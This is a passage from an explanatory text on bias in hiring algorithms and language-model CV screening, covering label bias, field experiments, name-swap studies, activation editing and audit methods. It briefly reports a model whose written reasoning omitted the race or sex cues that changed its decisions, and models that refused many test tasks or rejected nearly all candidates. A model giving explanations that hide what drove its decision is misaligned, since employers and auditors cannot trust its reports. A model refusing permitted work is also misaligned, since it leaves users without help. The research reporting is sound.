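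Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever the comparison group is large enough and the features are informative enough. For example, it works if the affected group makes up at most a third of the people and the accurate rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of them. It also works when good members of the affected group are missing from the data rather than mislabelled.

A stricter constraint, equalized odds, also requires the model to accept the same share of each group's applicants who were recorded as poor. It fails here because the accurate rule accepts 40 percent of these applicants in the affected group, many of whom are actually good, but 20 percent in the other group. Blum and Stangl also reject equal selection rates, which rule out the accurate rule if good people are missing from the data. But nobody is missing in this example, so equal selection rates would lead to the accurate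 rule too.

Another remedy is to give some cases more weight in training. Here, giving triple weight to each affected-group applicant recorded as good would be enough to restore the accurate rule. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can fail when managers mislabel some of the group's good people and the data also lack many of its poor ones. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also uses weights, partly because changing the labels could legally count as training on falsified data.

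The weakest assumption is that mislabelling is random. A manager with β = 1.2 and a bar of 60 would mislabel exactly the affected-group members worth between 60 and 72. The people still recorded as good would be the best in the group, and they would probably look strong more often than good people in general. The accurate rule would then seem to accept too many of them, so the equal opportunity constraint would correct only part of the bias. The theorem also requires the two groups to have the same share of good people. An employer can't confirm this from biased labels, which is also the problem with a proportional shortlist.

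### Can a model do better than the recruiters it learned from?

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can correct the bias if the recruiters were inconsistent. For example, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. The conventional candidate would pass the interview 20 percent of the time, and the unconventional one 40 percent. He prefers the conventional candidate but sometimes picks the other on a whim. The database records only whether each candidate got an offer, so anyone he didn't interview counts as a failure.

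If the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate 30 percent of the time, the success rates in the data are 0.3 × 40 = 12 percent for unconventional candidates and 0.7 × 20 = 14 percent for conventional ones. A model trained on these data would always pick the conventional candidate and so do worse than the recruiter. If he picks the unconventional candidate 40 percent of the time, the rates are 16 and 12 percent, and the model would always pick the unconventional candidate, who is the better one. The model's choice switches when the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate one-third of the time. If he always picks the conventional candidate, the data contain no evidence that this is a mistake.

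Bias in the interviews makes it harder for the model to learn to prefer unconventional candidates. If interviewers passed these candidates only half as often as they deserved, the recruiter would have to choose them more than half the time before the model preferred them.

Cowgill tested a model in a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The model was trained to predict whether past applicants had received an offer, a label that can pass on bias. It scored about 40,000 applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. A random half of these automatically got an interview, while human screeners decided whether to interview the rest. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

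Candidates whom the model chose but the screeners would have rejected were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both would have chosen, and 18 percent more likely to accept one. The model's picks were also more productive once hired, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, though Cowgill measured this in lines of code, which is crude. The gains came largely from people without referrals, prior experience or degrees from elite colleges. The experiment is good evidence that a model can choose better than screeners. Cowgill also lists women and racial minorities among those who benefited, but the section for subgroup results in the 2020 draft is blank, so the evidence about race and sex is weak.

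Li and colleagues have much better data on race. They studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters there rejected 95 percent of applicants on their CVs alone. The researchers trained a standard model to predict who would be hired if interviewed, and compared it with one that also explores:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

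An applicant with a predicted chance of 20 percent and an uncertainty of 2 points scores about 24. An applicant with a chance of 15 percent and an uncertainty of 6 points scores about 27 and ranks higher. The exploring model gives unfamiliar applicants this bonus because interviewing them improves its later predictions. This is nearly the opposite of statistical discrimination, in which an employer who is unsure about someone falls back on the group average.

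| Method of choosing interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

About 13 percent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The standard model picked people far more likely to be hired, but it more than halved these groups' share of interviews. When the researchers trained it to predict job offers instead of hires, the share fell below 2 percent, although the two targets sound almost the same.

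The company never used either model, so Li and colleagues estimated the models' hiring rates from similar applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. They also defined quality as being hired by this company, so any bias among its interviewers would affect the results. They had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. In this small sample, the applicants whom recruiters would have preferred were less likely to get the top rating, so there is no sign that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired to find better employees.

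There was no bias reversal, apparently because one of Rambachan and Roth's conditions was absent. Screeners do not seem to have been spotting valuable qualities that the database missed. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If screeners had been spotting such qualities, the strict ones should have chosen stronger people, but the people they chose were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient screeners. This may be common when recruiters see only a CV, because the database contains nearly everything they know.

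The researchers also made the standard model choose interviewees in proportion to each group's share of applicants, and the hiring rate dropped to about 10 percent. This is weak evidence against the proportional rules of Celis and colleagues, because their theorems concern long lists and this quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, which had about five interview places. The model had to take roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, however strong or weak that batch's candidates were, while the exploring model could take several from one batch and none from the next.

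### How a model differs from a biased recruiter

A ranking model can apply the same systematic discount as a person, so the mathematics of β describes both, but the psychology of implicit bias applies only to the person. The model has no intentions or stated views that its bias could contradict. It also cannot correct its bias by becoming aware of it. The basketball referees' bias disappeared after newspapers covered it, but a model's bias remains until someone changes the model.

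Recruiters disagree with one another, so an applicant rejected by one firm may succeed at the next. A model, however, makes the same error every time, and many firms may buy it from the same supplier. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies work with a single hiring analytics firm, HireVue, although they may not all use the same model. A consistent model also removes the arbitrary variation in decisions that, in Cowgill's theory, the next model could learn from.

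On the other hand, a model is much easier to test than a recruiter. An investigator can submit the same application to it thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. A correspondence study cannot do this with a recruiter, because it would waste the employer's time and arouse suspicion.

Employers often keep a person in charge of the final decision, but that person may simply follow the model. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners who knew the algorithm's choice agreed with it for 85 percent of the applicants who had not withdrawn, compared with 60 percent when they judged independently. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of certain races. Norton (2026) covers two University of Washington studies of this problem in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time,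 Research Says*.

Deferring to a model can also help applicants if the model is less biased than the person. In a field experiment by the economist Mallory Avery and co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. Another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI assessment of interviews predicted applicants' later success in the job market substantially better than recruiters did.

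### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known failure is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reported that a team had been working since 2014 on programs that rated applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company knew that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) explains that the programs had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men.

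Amazon's hiring tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges, according to the ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. Engineers made the tool treat such terms as neutral. But Amazon had dropped it by early 2017 because the company couldn't be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

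A shortage of women in the training data would make predictions about women less certain but would not by itself make them lower, though many people cite this case as proof that a model trained mostly on men will reject women. The labels probably also reflected past hiring decisions, but press accounts don't make clear what the programs were trained to predict. The tool may also have worked poorly in general, since it was returning results "almost at random", according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which carried the Reuters report.

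### Does hiding group membership help?

Amazon's engineers were trying to hide applicants' sex from the software, much as orchestras had tried to hide it from human judges by putting musicians behind a screen at auditions. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, analysed records from eight major orchestras, covering 7,065 people and 588 audition rounds between the late 1950s and 1995. Because many musicians auditioned more than once, they could compare how the same person did with and without a screen. They concluded that the screen made women more likely to advance and to be hired.

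The study became famous long before critics questioned it. The data scientist Jonatan Pallesen, quoted by Hot Air (2019), found no statistically significant evidence that blind auditions helped women. *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the much-quoted figure of a 50 percent improvement came from. Goldin replied that it came from isolating cases involving the same people.

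Goldin and Rouse said in their abstract that some estimates had large standard errors and that one persistent effect was in the opposite direction. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) quotes Gelman as saying that the evidence "was all in plain sight". The study is famous more for its story than for its statistics, which are suggestive but too imprecise to show how much a screen helps.

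*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a randomised trial in France in which participating firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when CVs were anonymous. The firms had volunteered, and they seem to have been unusually well disposed towards minorities. Hiding names also stopped recruiters from making allowances, for example by overlooking a weak spot in the CV of someone who had faced more obstacles. Anonymity removes favourable as well as unfavourable treatment. American universities that now prefer women for new professorships would probably hire fewer women if they could hide candidates' sex.

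The effect of hiding group membership from an algorithm depends on whether the bias is in the labels or the features. If the labels are biased, hiding group membership helps, but proxies can bring back part of the discount, as the college did in the earlier example. If a feature is biased, hiding group membership can preserve the bias. Suppose referees score affected-group members with β = 1.2, but the label measures performance accurately. A model that sees group membership can learn that a reference score of 50 should be read as 60 for an affected-group applicant. Without group membership or any proxies for it, the model has to treat everyone with a score of 50 alike, so it underrates affected-group applicants.

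Hiding group membership can also remove an advantage. When Li and colleagues withheld race, ethnicity and sex from their exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24 to 14 percent, still higher than among the applicants recruiters chose to interview. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent, and the White share fell from 33 to 23 percent. The hiring rate dropped only slightly. Asian applicants had been getting small exploration bonuses because most applicants were Asian. Without race in the data, their education and work histories looked more unusual.

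Rambachan and Roth show that bias reversal still occurs if the remaining features reveal group membership perfectly. If they reveal it only partly, greater bias among recruiters can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

As a compromise, engineers can use group membership to reweight the training data but leave it out of the model's features. Human decision-makers have no equivalent option. Reweighting can correct biased labels, but it doesn't give the model the information needed to identify which applicants had biased referees.

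## Do language models show implicit bias when screening applicants?

An employer with no hiring records of its own can still automate screening by giving CVs to a general-purpose language model, a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and asking it which applicants to interview. That text contains many stereotypes, but developers also train these models to avoid prejudiced answers. A model can then reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it when making a decision, which resembles the puzzle that led psychologists to the idea of implicit bias. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Yet when it had to assign Ben and Julia to lead workshops on management and weddings,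 it was more likely to give management to Ben.

### From word vectors to prompts

The first IAT-style tests of software used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan took word lists from psychology, mostly from IATs, and measured how close the vectors were. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each name, the test calculates

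association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

The score is the gap between the two groups' average associations, divided by the standard deviation across all the names. If White-sounding names average 0.05, Black-sounding names average −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the score is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2. The embeddings reproduced all ten human patterns that the researchers looked for. One test used names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback study.

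Companies often keep their models' vectors private, and vectors may not show what a model will output once its developers have trained it to avoid prejudice. Bai and colleagues therefore put the test into a prompt. They gave a model two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, half of them fitting one side of a stereotype and half the other, and told it to write one of the two names beside each word. The score is

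share of the first half paired as the stereotype predicts + share of the second half paired that way − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" beside five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" beside five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to score higher.

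The most striking result was on race, where GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". But these words are also colours, and "black" has negative meanings in English that have nothing to do with people. The bias was smaller when the test used African names instead. The format can also exaggerate weak associations. A model that always outputs the likelier of two options will get the maximum score whether it gives the stereotypical option a probability of 51% or 99%. A human D-score at least depends on how much slower the person was with one set of pairings than with the other.

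### Counting reasoning steps

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, objected that word pairings show what a model outputs but not how it produces that output. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one condition, they instructed the model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and in the other they reversed the rule. The model then had to sort a name, such as Steve. Lee and Lai counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's reasoning and treated them like response times in the human IAT. In their illustration, sorting Steve takes 64 tokens under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one.

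OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. Three other models showed the same pattern in most of the ten tests, though the differences were often smaller. But on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It also refused 21 percent of the tasks, mostly under the stereotypical rule, and its reasoning often identified the exercise as an IAT. Most of o3-mini's refusals came under the reversed rule.

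A model's longer reasoning, like a person's slower key press, can have more than one cause. The model may have more trouble applying the rule, or it may spend more steps checking whether to apply it, much as response caution can raise a person's D-score. Claude's results look more like checking. Lee and Lai analysed the reasoning of the models that disclosed it, but its content did not readily explain the differences in length. They also point out that nobody told the models to hurry, whereas the human test depends on speed.

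### Does reasoning reduce the bias?

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, went back to Bai and colleagues' word-pairing test and ran it with and without reasoning. They used the fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, with 50 runs of each. The average scores were:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
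| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most convincing, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they prompted it to think step by step.

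Reasoning may help some models and not others because it gives some a chance to recognise a stereotype and apply their training against it. Apsel and Jones first suspected that reasoning disrupts learned associations in general. They tested this with words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral but which usually appears near bad things, and "restore", which usually appears near good ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so the first explanation seems likelier. The results by topic also fit the idea that models are recognising stereotypes. The reduction was largest for race and guilt, an obvious stereotype, and close to zero for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

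If that is right, the lower scores may not carry over to hiring. A CV with a name at the top is harder to recognise as a test of stereotypes than a request to match "Ben" and "Julia" with "office" and "wedding".

### What "implicit" can mean for a model

None of these tests shows that a model has unconscious attitudes, and Bai and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not. They use "implicit" to mean that their method measures associations indirectly. Answers that a model gives without reasoning first are roughly comparable to "automatic" responses in people. Apsel and Jones add that human implicit bias may come from learning which things occur together, which is also how language models learn. This fits the view that IAT scores reflect a person's surroundings, if we treat the training text as the model's surroundings.

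Whether a model can detect its own bias depends on the prompt. GPT-4 largely failed to detect bias when Bai and colleagues had it moderate its own responses. But *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairings when prompted to reconsider its answer.

For an employer, the useful definition of implicit bias is close to De Houwer's but omits intention. A model has implicit bias if group cues change its decisions even though it produces statements against prejudice when asked. Word pairings alone cannot establish this, just as an IAT score cannot establish that a recruiter discriminates.

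### Do the scores predict decisions?

Bai and colleagues tested whether models' scores on a word-pairing test were related to their decisions. They had models write short profiles of two people and then assign the two people to two roles. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the White candidate for an executive's. Across GPT-4's prompts, each extra point on the word-pairing score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 2.7. If GPT-4 made the stereotypical decision 50 percent of the time at a score of 0, it would do so 73 percent of the time at a score of 1.

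That is far stronger than anything in the human literature, but the design favours a strong link. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it had already written out its pairings when it made the decision. The decisions also used the same concepts as the word lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make them less realistic. And the task was to match two people to two roles, so one person had to get the worse role. GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time, yes or no. It approved of women studying science 91 percent of the time and humanities 100 percent of the time.

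Most screening is closer to the second task, because the employer wants to know whether an applicant is good enough for a particular job. Name-swap tests, which are correspondence studies with a model in place of the employer, provide better evidence.

### Name-swap tests of CV screening

Early tests gave conflicting results about who benefits. For *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put 120 names on real CVs and used three embedding models to rank the CVs by their similarity to job descriptions. The models favoured White names 85 percent of the time and women's names only 11 percent of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's, according to the University of Washington (2024). In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues found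 that models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. They used about 361,000 fictitious CVs, according to *AI in hiring*, their summary for VoxDev. These biases were only about 1 to 2 percent, according to Karvonen and Marks in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025).

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest comparison of recent models. It copied the design of Kline and colleagues' experiment with large American employers. For each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, the researchers made four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Fourteen models then answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview.

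Only pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the White applicant alone in 953 pairs and the Black applicant alone in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

This exceeds the gap among human employers that Gao and colleagues cite from Kline and colleagues' experiment, which is 1.6 points after accounting for differences between employers and occupations. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine gaps are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, ten later models favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives results for six of the models. A plus sign means that the model favoured White or male names, and a minus sign that it favoured Black or female names.

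| Model | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

A separate project tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and also found slightly higher ratings for women and racial minorities, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*.

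Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' training against prejudice first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but the study did not test it and included only one older model, from 2023. A model's age also can't be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues found a preference for women in tests that included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured men in Gao and colleagues' study.

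These results also count against using word pairings to predict hiring decisions. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B had average scores of 0.52 and 0.46 on Apsel and Jones's test, which indicate strong stereotyping. When the models screened applicants in Gao and colleagues' study, Gemini slightly favoured Black names and showed no gender gap, while Llama showed no clear racial gap and favoured women. The comparison is rough, because the pairing scores also cover religion and health. Still, a prediction based only on those scores would have got the direction of bias wrong, as would one based only on the IAT scores of the educators in Axt's experiments.

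### Why do the results differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests measure. Wilson and Caliskan's 85 percent is the share of comparisons in which White names came out ahead, not the size of their advantage. A group can win most comparisons even if its names raise the similarity score by only a tiny, consistent amount. Gao and colleagues measured how often the name changed a decision and found that it rarely did. Training a chatbot to give unprejudiced answers also may not affect embedding models, which produce similarity scores rather than answers.

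The hiring bar also matters. Suppose a model in effect scores applicants on a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and a certain kind of name adds one point. The gap in acceptance rates then depends on where the bar is:

| Bar | Accepted without the extra point | Accepted with it | Gap, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 |
| 70 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
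| 80 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The same preference produces a gap nearly nine times as large when the bar is in the middle, because more applicants are close enough to it for one point to matter. A model that accepts almost everyone in a test may therefore seem fair, then produce a wide gap when an employer asks it to be more selective. Moving the bar can change the size of the gap but not which group it favors.

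Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, found that gender, ethnicity and the order in which candidates were listed could all influence which one a model picked. If a model has no gender preference but picks whoever comes first 60 percent of the time, a test that always lists the woman first will appear to show a 60–40 preference for women. Researchers can avoid this by running every pair in both orders. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, the order effect could favor some ethnic groups over others, because surnames differ between them.

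### Realistic prompts

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for short prompts, then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. They kept an instruction against bias in every prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same CVs when the prompt included details about Meta. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants.

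The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language from Meta's description. That language, which mentions people from all backgrounds, might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Asking the models to reason before deciding eliminated the racial gap in the Meta prompt, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. A change in the acceptance threshold might explain part of this, though the researchers did not test that. They used an older version of Claude for the 10 percent condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

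Removing names would not have been enough to remove the bias, because the open models also responded to applicants' colleges. Karvonen and Marks took names off the CVs and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

The researchers examined 63 CVs for which changing the applicant's apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. This is probably the closest language models come to the popular idea of implicit bias, in which a recruiter sincerely gives neutral reasons for a decision that depended on a name. For a model, however, it shows only that the written reasons left out something that affected the decision. An employer who checks a model by reading its explanations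 will miss this kind of bias.

### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long vector, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, took the difference, and rescaled it to get a direction that roughly represents race. They did the same for gender. During screening, they then changed every activation as follows:

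new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about White applicants average 6 along the race direction and texts about Black applicants average 2, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an applicant at 2.5 and an applicant at 5.8 to 4. Everything else in the vector, including what it represents about skills and experience, stays the same if it is independent of that direction.

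The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It worked on real CVs, which is encouraging because Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples. It also reduced the bias from colleges, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from them and not just responding to prestige. On a general knowledge test, three of the four edited models lost about one percentage point or less, but Gemma-3 12B, the smaller of the two Gemma-3 models tested, lost 3.7.

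Editing the model's activations is more reliable than adding another sentence to the prompt, but it requires access to them, so an employer that rents a commercial model would need the developer to make the edit. Like hiding group membership, it also prevents the model from adjusting for bias in an applicant's reference.

### Do human reviewers correct the bias?

Many employers have a person review a model's recommendations, which helps only if the person notices when they are biased. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 Americans recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two were equally qualified and from one other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations from a simulated AI system. For high-status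 jobs, they chose more White than non-White candidates this often:

| AI recommendations | Participants who chose a White majority |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants reproduced the system's preferences almost exactly. The 90 percent figure needs some care, though. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. When 90 percent of participants choose a White majority, White candidates get

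0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 63 percent

of the interview places, up from about 50 percent without AI. That is a serious distortion, but much smaller than the headline number suggests.

Neither participants' scores on an IAT about race and status nor their stated beliefs about racial groups helped predict their choices. People who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent. Taking the IAT before the screening task seemed to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. If the effect is real, it probably comes from drawing people's attention to race, since it did not depend on their scores.

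The experiment made it easy to defer to the AI. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could follow a biased recommendation without choosing someone worse, and they had no colleagues to answer to. Most had little or no experience of hiring, though some press coverage called them recruiters. Professional screeners might resist more, although those in Cowgill's experiment also moved towards the algorithm's choices when they could see them. A simple precaution is to have reviewers record their own choices before they see the model's, since participants treated the groups almost equally when they judged high-status applicants without the AI.

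## What can an audit of a selection tool detect?

Reviewers who follow a tool's recommendations do little to correct its bias, so employers and regulators also audit the tool. An auditor can compare selection rates between groups, swap names on applications, follow up on the people selected, count errors in each group or check the labels the tool learned from. Auditors using different methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

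In a hypothetical example, a tool screens applicants whose true values are spread evenly from 40 to 80 in both groups, and anyone with a true value of at least 60 would do the job well. Managers with a bias factor β of 1.2 rated earlier applicants, and the tool rates new applicants exactly as they would. The tool isn't given names, but it infers group from colleges, former employers and other proxies. With a pass mark of 60, it accepts comparison-group applicants with a true value of at least 60 and affected-group applicants with a true value of at least 72. It therefore accepts half of the comparison group and a fifth of the affected group.

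### Selection rates and the four-fifths threshold

The simplest audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Here that ratio is 20/50 = 0.4. American auditors usually compare it with 0.8, a threshold from the 1978 guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. Under this four-fifths rule, a lower ratio counts as evidence of adverse impact, a selection gap large enough to justify a closer look. The EEOC has called the threshold "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. The agency now plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

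A ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance, so auditors may also require statistical significance:

z = (difference in selection rates) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and a z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.78 but z is only about 1.6. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same rates, z is about 5.

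A tool can also pass the threshold while rejecting one group twenty times as often as another. If it accepts 80 percent of the first group and 99 percent of the second, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.81. Kline and colleagues found a racial gap in replies at large American employers that amounts to a ratio of about 0.92, so those companies would pass as a group, even though some of them discriminate.

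A more basic problem is that the ratio measures bias only if the applicant pools are alike. Suppose the tool in the example were fair, but affected-group applicants were worth less by a factor of 1.2, with values from about 33 to 67. A fifth of them would reach the cutoff of 60, and the ratio would again be 0.4. Or suppose the managers' discount remains, but affected-group applicants are stronger, with values from 48 to 96. The discount turns these into scores from 40 to 80, so half of each group passes and the ratio is 1. But the tool still rejects the quarter of affected-group applicants worth between 60 and 72, who would pass without the discount.

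### Name-swap tests

Differences between applicant pools don't affect a name-swap test, because it compares applications that are identical except for the name. An auditor can also run the test before anyone uses the tool, since it requires no data on later performance.

The tool in the example would pass an audit that changes only applicants' names, with a gap of zero, because it never reads names. It marks applicants down based on their colleges and former employers, which stay the same when the auditor changes a name. Removing names from the input, a common precaution, therefore guarantees that a tool passes this audit but does not remove the bias in the labels.

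The auditor could also swap colleges, as Karvonen and Marks did, or any other proxy the auditor thinks of. Swapping colleges makes the result harder to interpret, because a college, unlike a name, may give more than a trace of real information about skills. A tool can also lower a group's scores through dozens of details that each have little effect.

### Following up the people selected

If a tool holds one group to a higher standard, the people it selects from that group should perform better on average than the others it selects. Averages can mislead, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's two departments showed, so it is better to compare people with the same score. In the example, a comparison-group employee who scores 60 performs at 60, and an affected-group employee who scores 60 performs at 72. That gap identifies the discount even if the applicant pools differ.

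The comparison works only if the discount did not also affect the measure of performance. If managers with the same β of 1.2 rate the new employees, they record the 72 as a 60. People with equal scores then get equal ratings, so the tool looks fair.

If scores are noisy and one group really has a lower average, its members will perform worse than other people with the same scores, even though nobody has favoured them. The employer also sees performance only for the people it hired, so it can't tell how anyone below the pass mark would have performed.

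### Errors and labels

Error rates measure how often the tool rejects applicants who would do the job well. The example tool accepts all such applicants in the comparison group, but in the affected group it accepts only those worth 72 to 80 and rejects the other 60 percent.

To find this out, the auditor needs to know who would have done well. If she uses the managers' past ratings, she will count affected-group applicants as good only if the managers rated them 60 or more, and the tool accepts all of those applicants. By that standard the tool makes no errors in either group. An employer could get better evidence by hiring a small random sample of the people its tool rejects, though few will want to.

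Unequal error rates do not prove bias either. Suppose that in every group, 80 percent of applicants whose features look strong are good, and 20 percent of those whose features look weak are good. A tool accepts everyone who looks strong. If half of a group of 1,000 look strong, the tool accepts 400 of its 500 good applicants, or 80 percent. If only a quarter of another group of 1,000 look strong, it accepts 200 of its 350 good applicants, or 57 percent. The tool treats applicants with the same features alike and is equally accurate for both groups, but it rejects a larger share of the good applicants in the second group.

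To check the labels, an auditor can show the managers who supply the ratings identical pieces of work under different names. This applies a name-swap test to the managers rather than the tool, and in the example it would expose the source of the tool's discount. She can also compare old ratings with results that managers did not score, such as sales.

Both checks have limits. The managers who gave the original ratings may have left, and a short work sample cannot show everything a manager learns from supervising someone for a year. Bias can also lower a person's objective results. Still, checking the labels is the only one of these audits that examines the source of the example tool's bias.

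### What pooled results hide

Even a simple ratio of acceptance rates can depend on which applications the auditor counts. A tool might screen 100 White and 100 Black applicants for each of two jobs. For the first job, it accepts 60 White and 40 Black applicants, so the Black acceptance rate is 0.67 times the White rate. For the second, it accepts 50 White and 60 Black applicants. When the auditor combines the jobs, the acceptance rates are 55 percent for White applicants and 50 percent for Black applicants, so the ratio is 0.91 and the tool passes.

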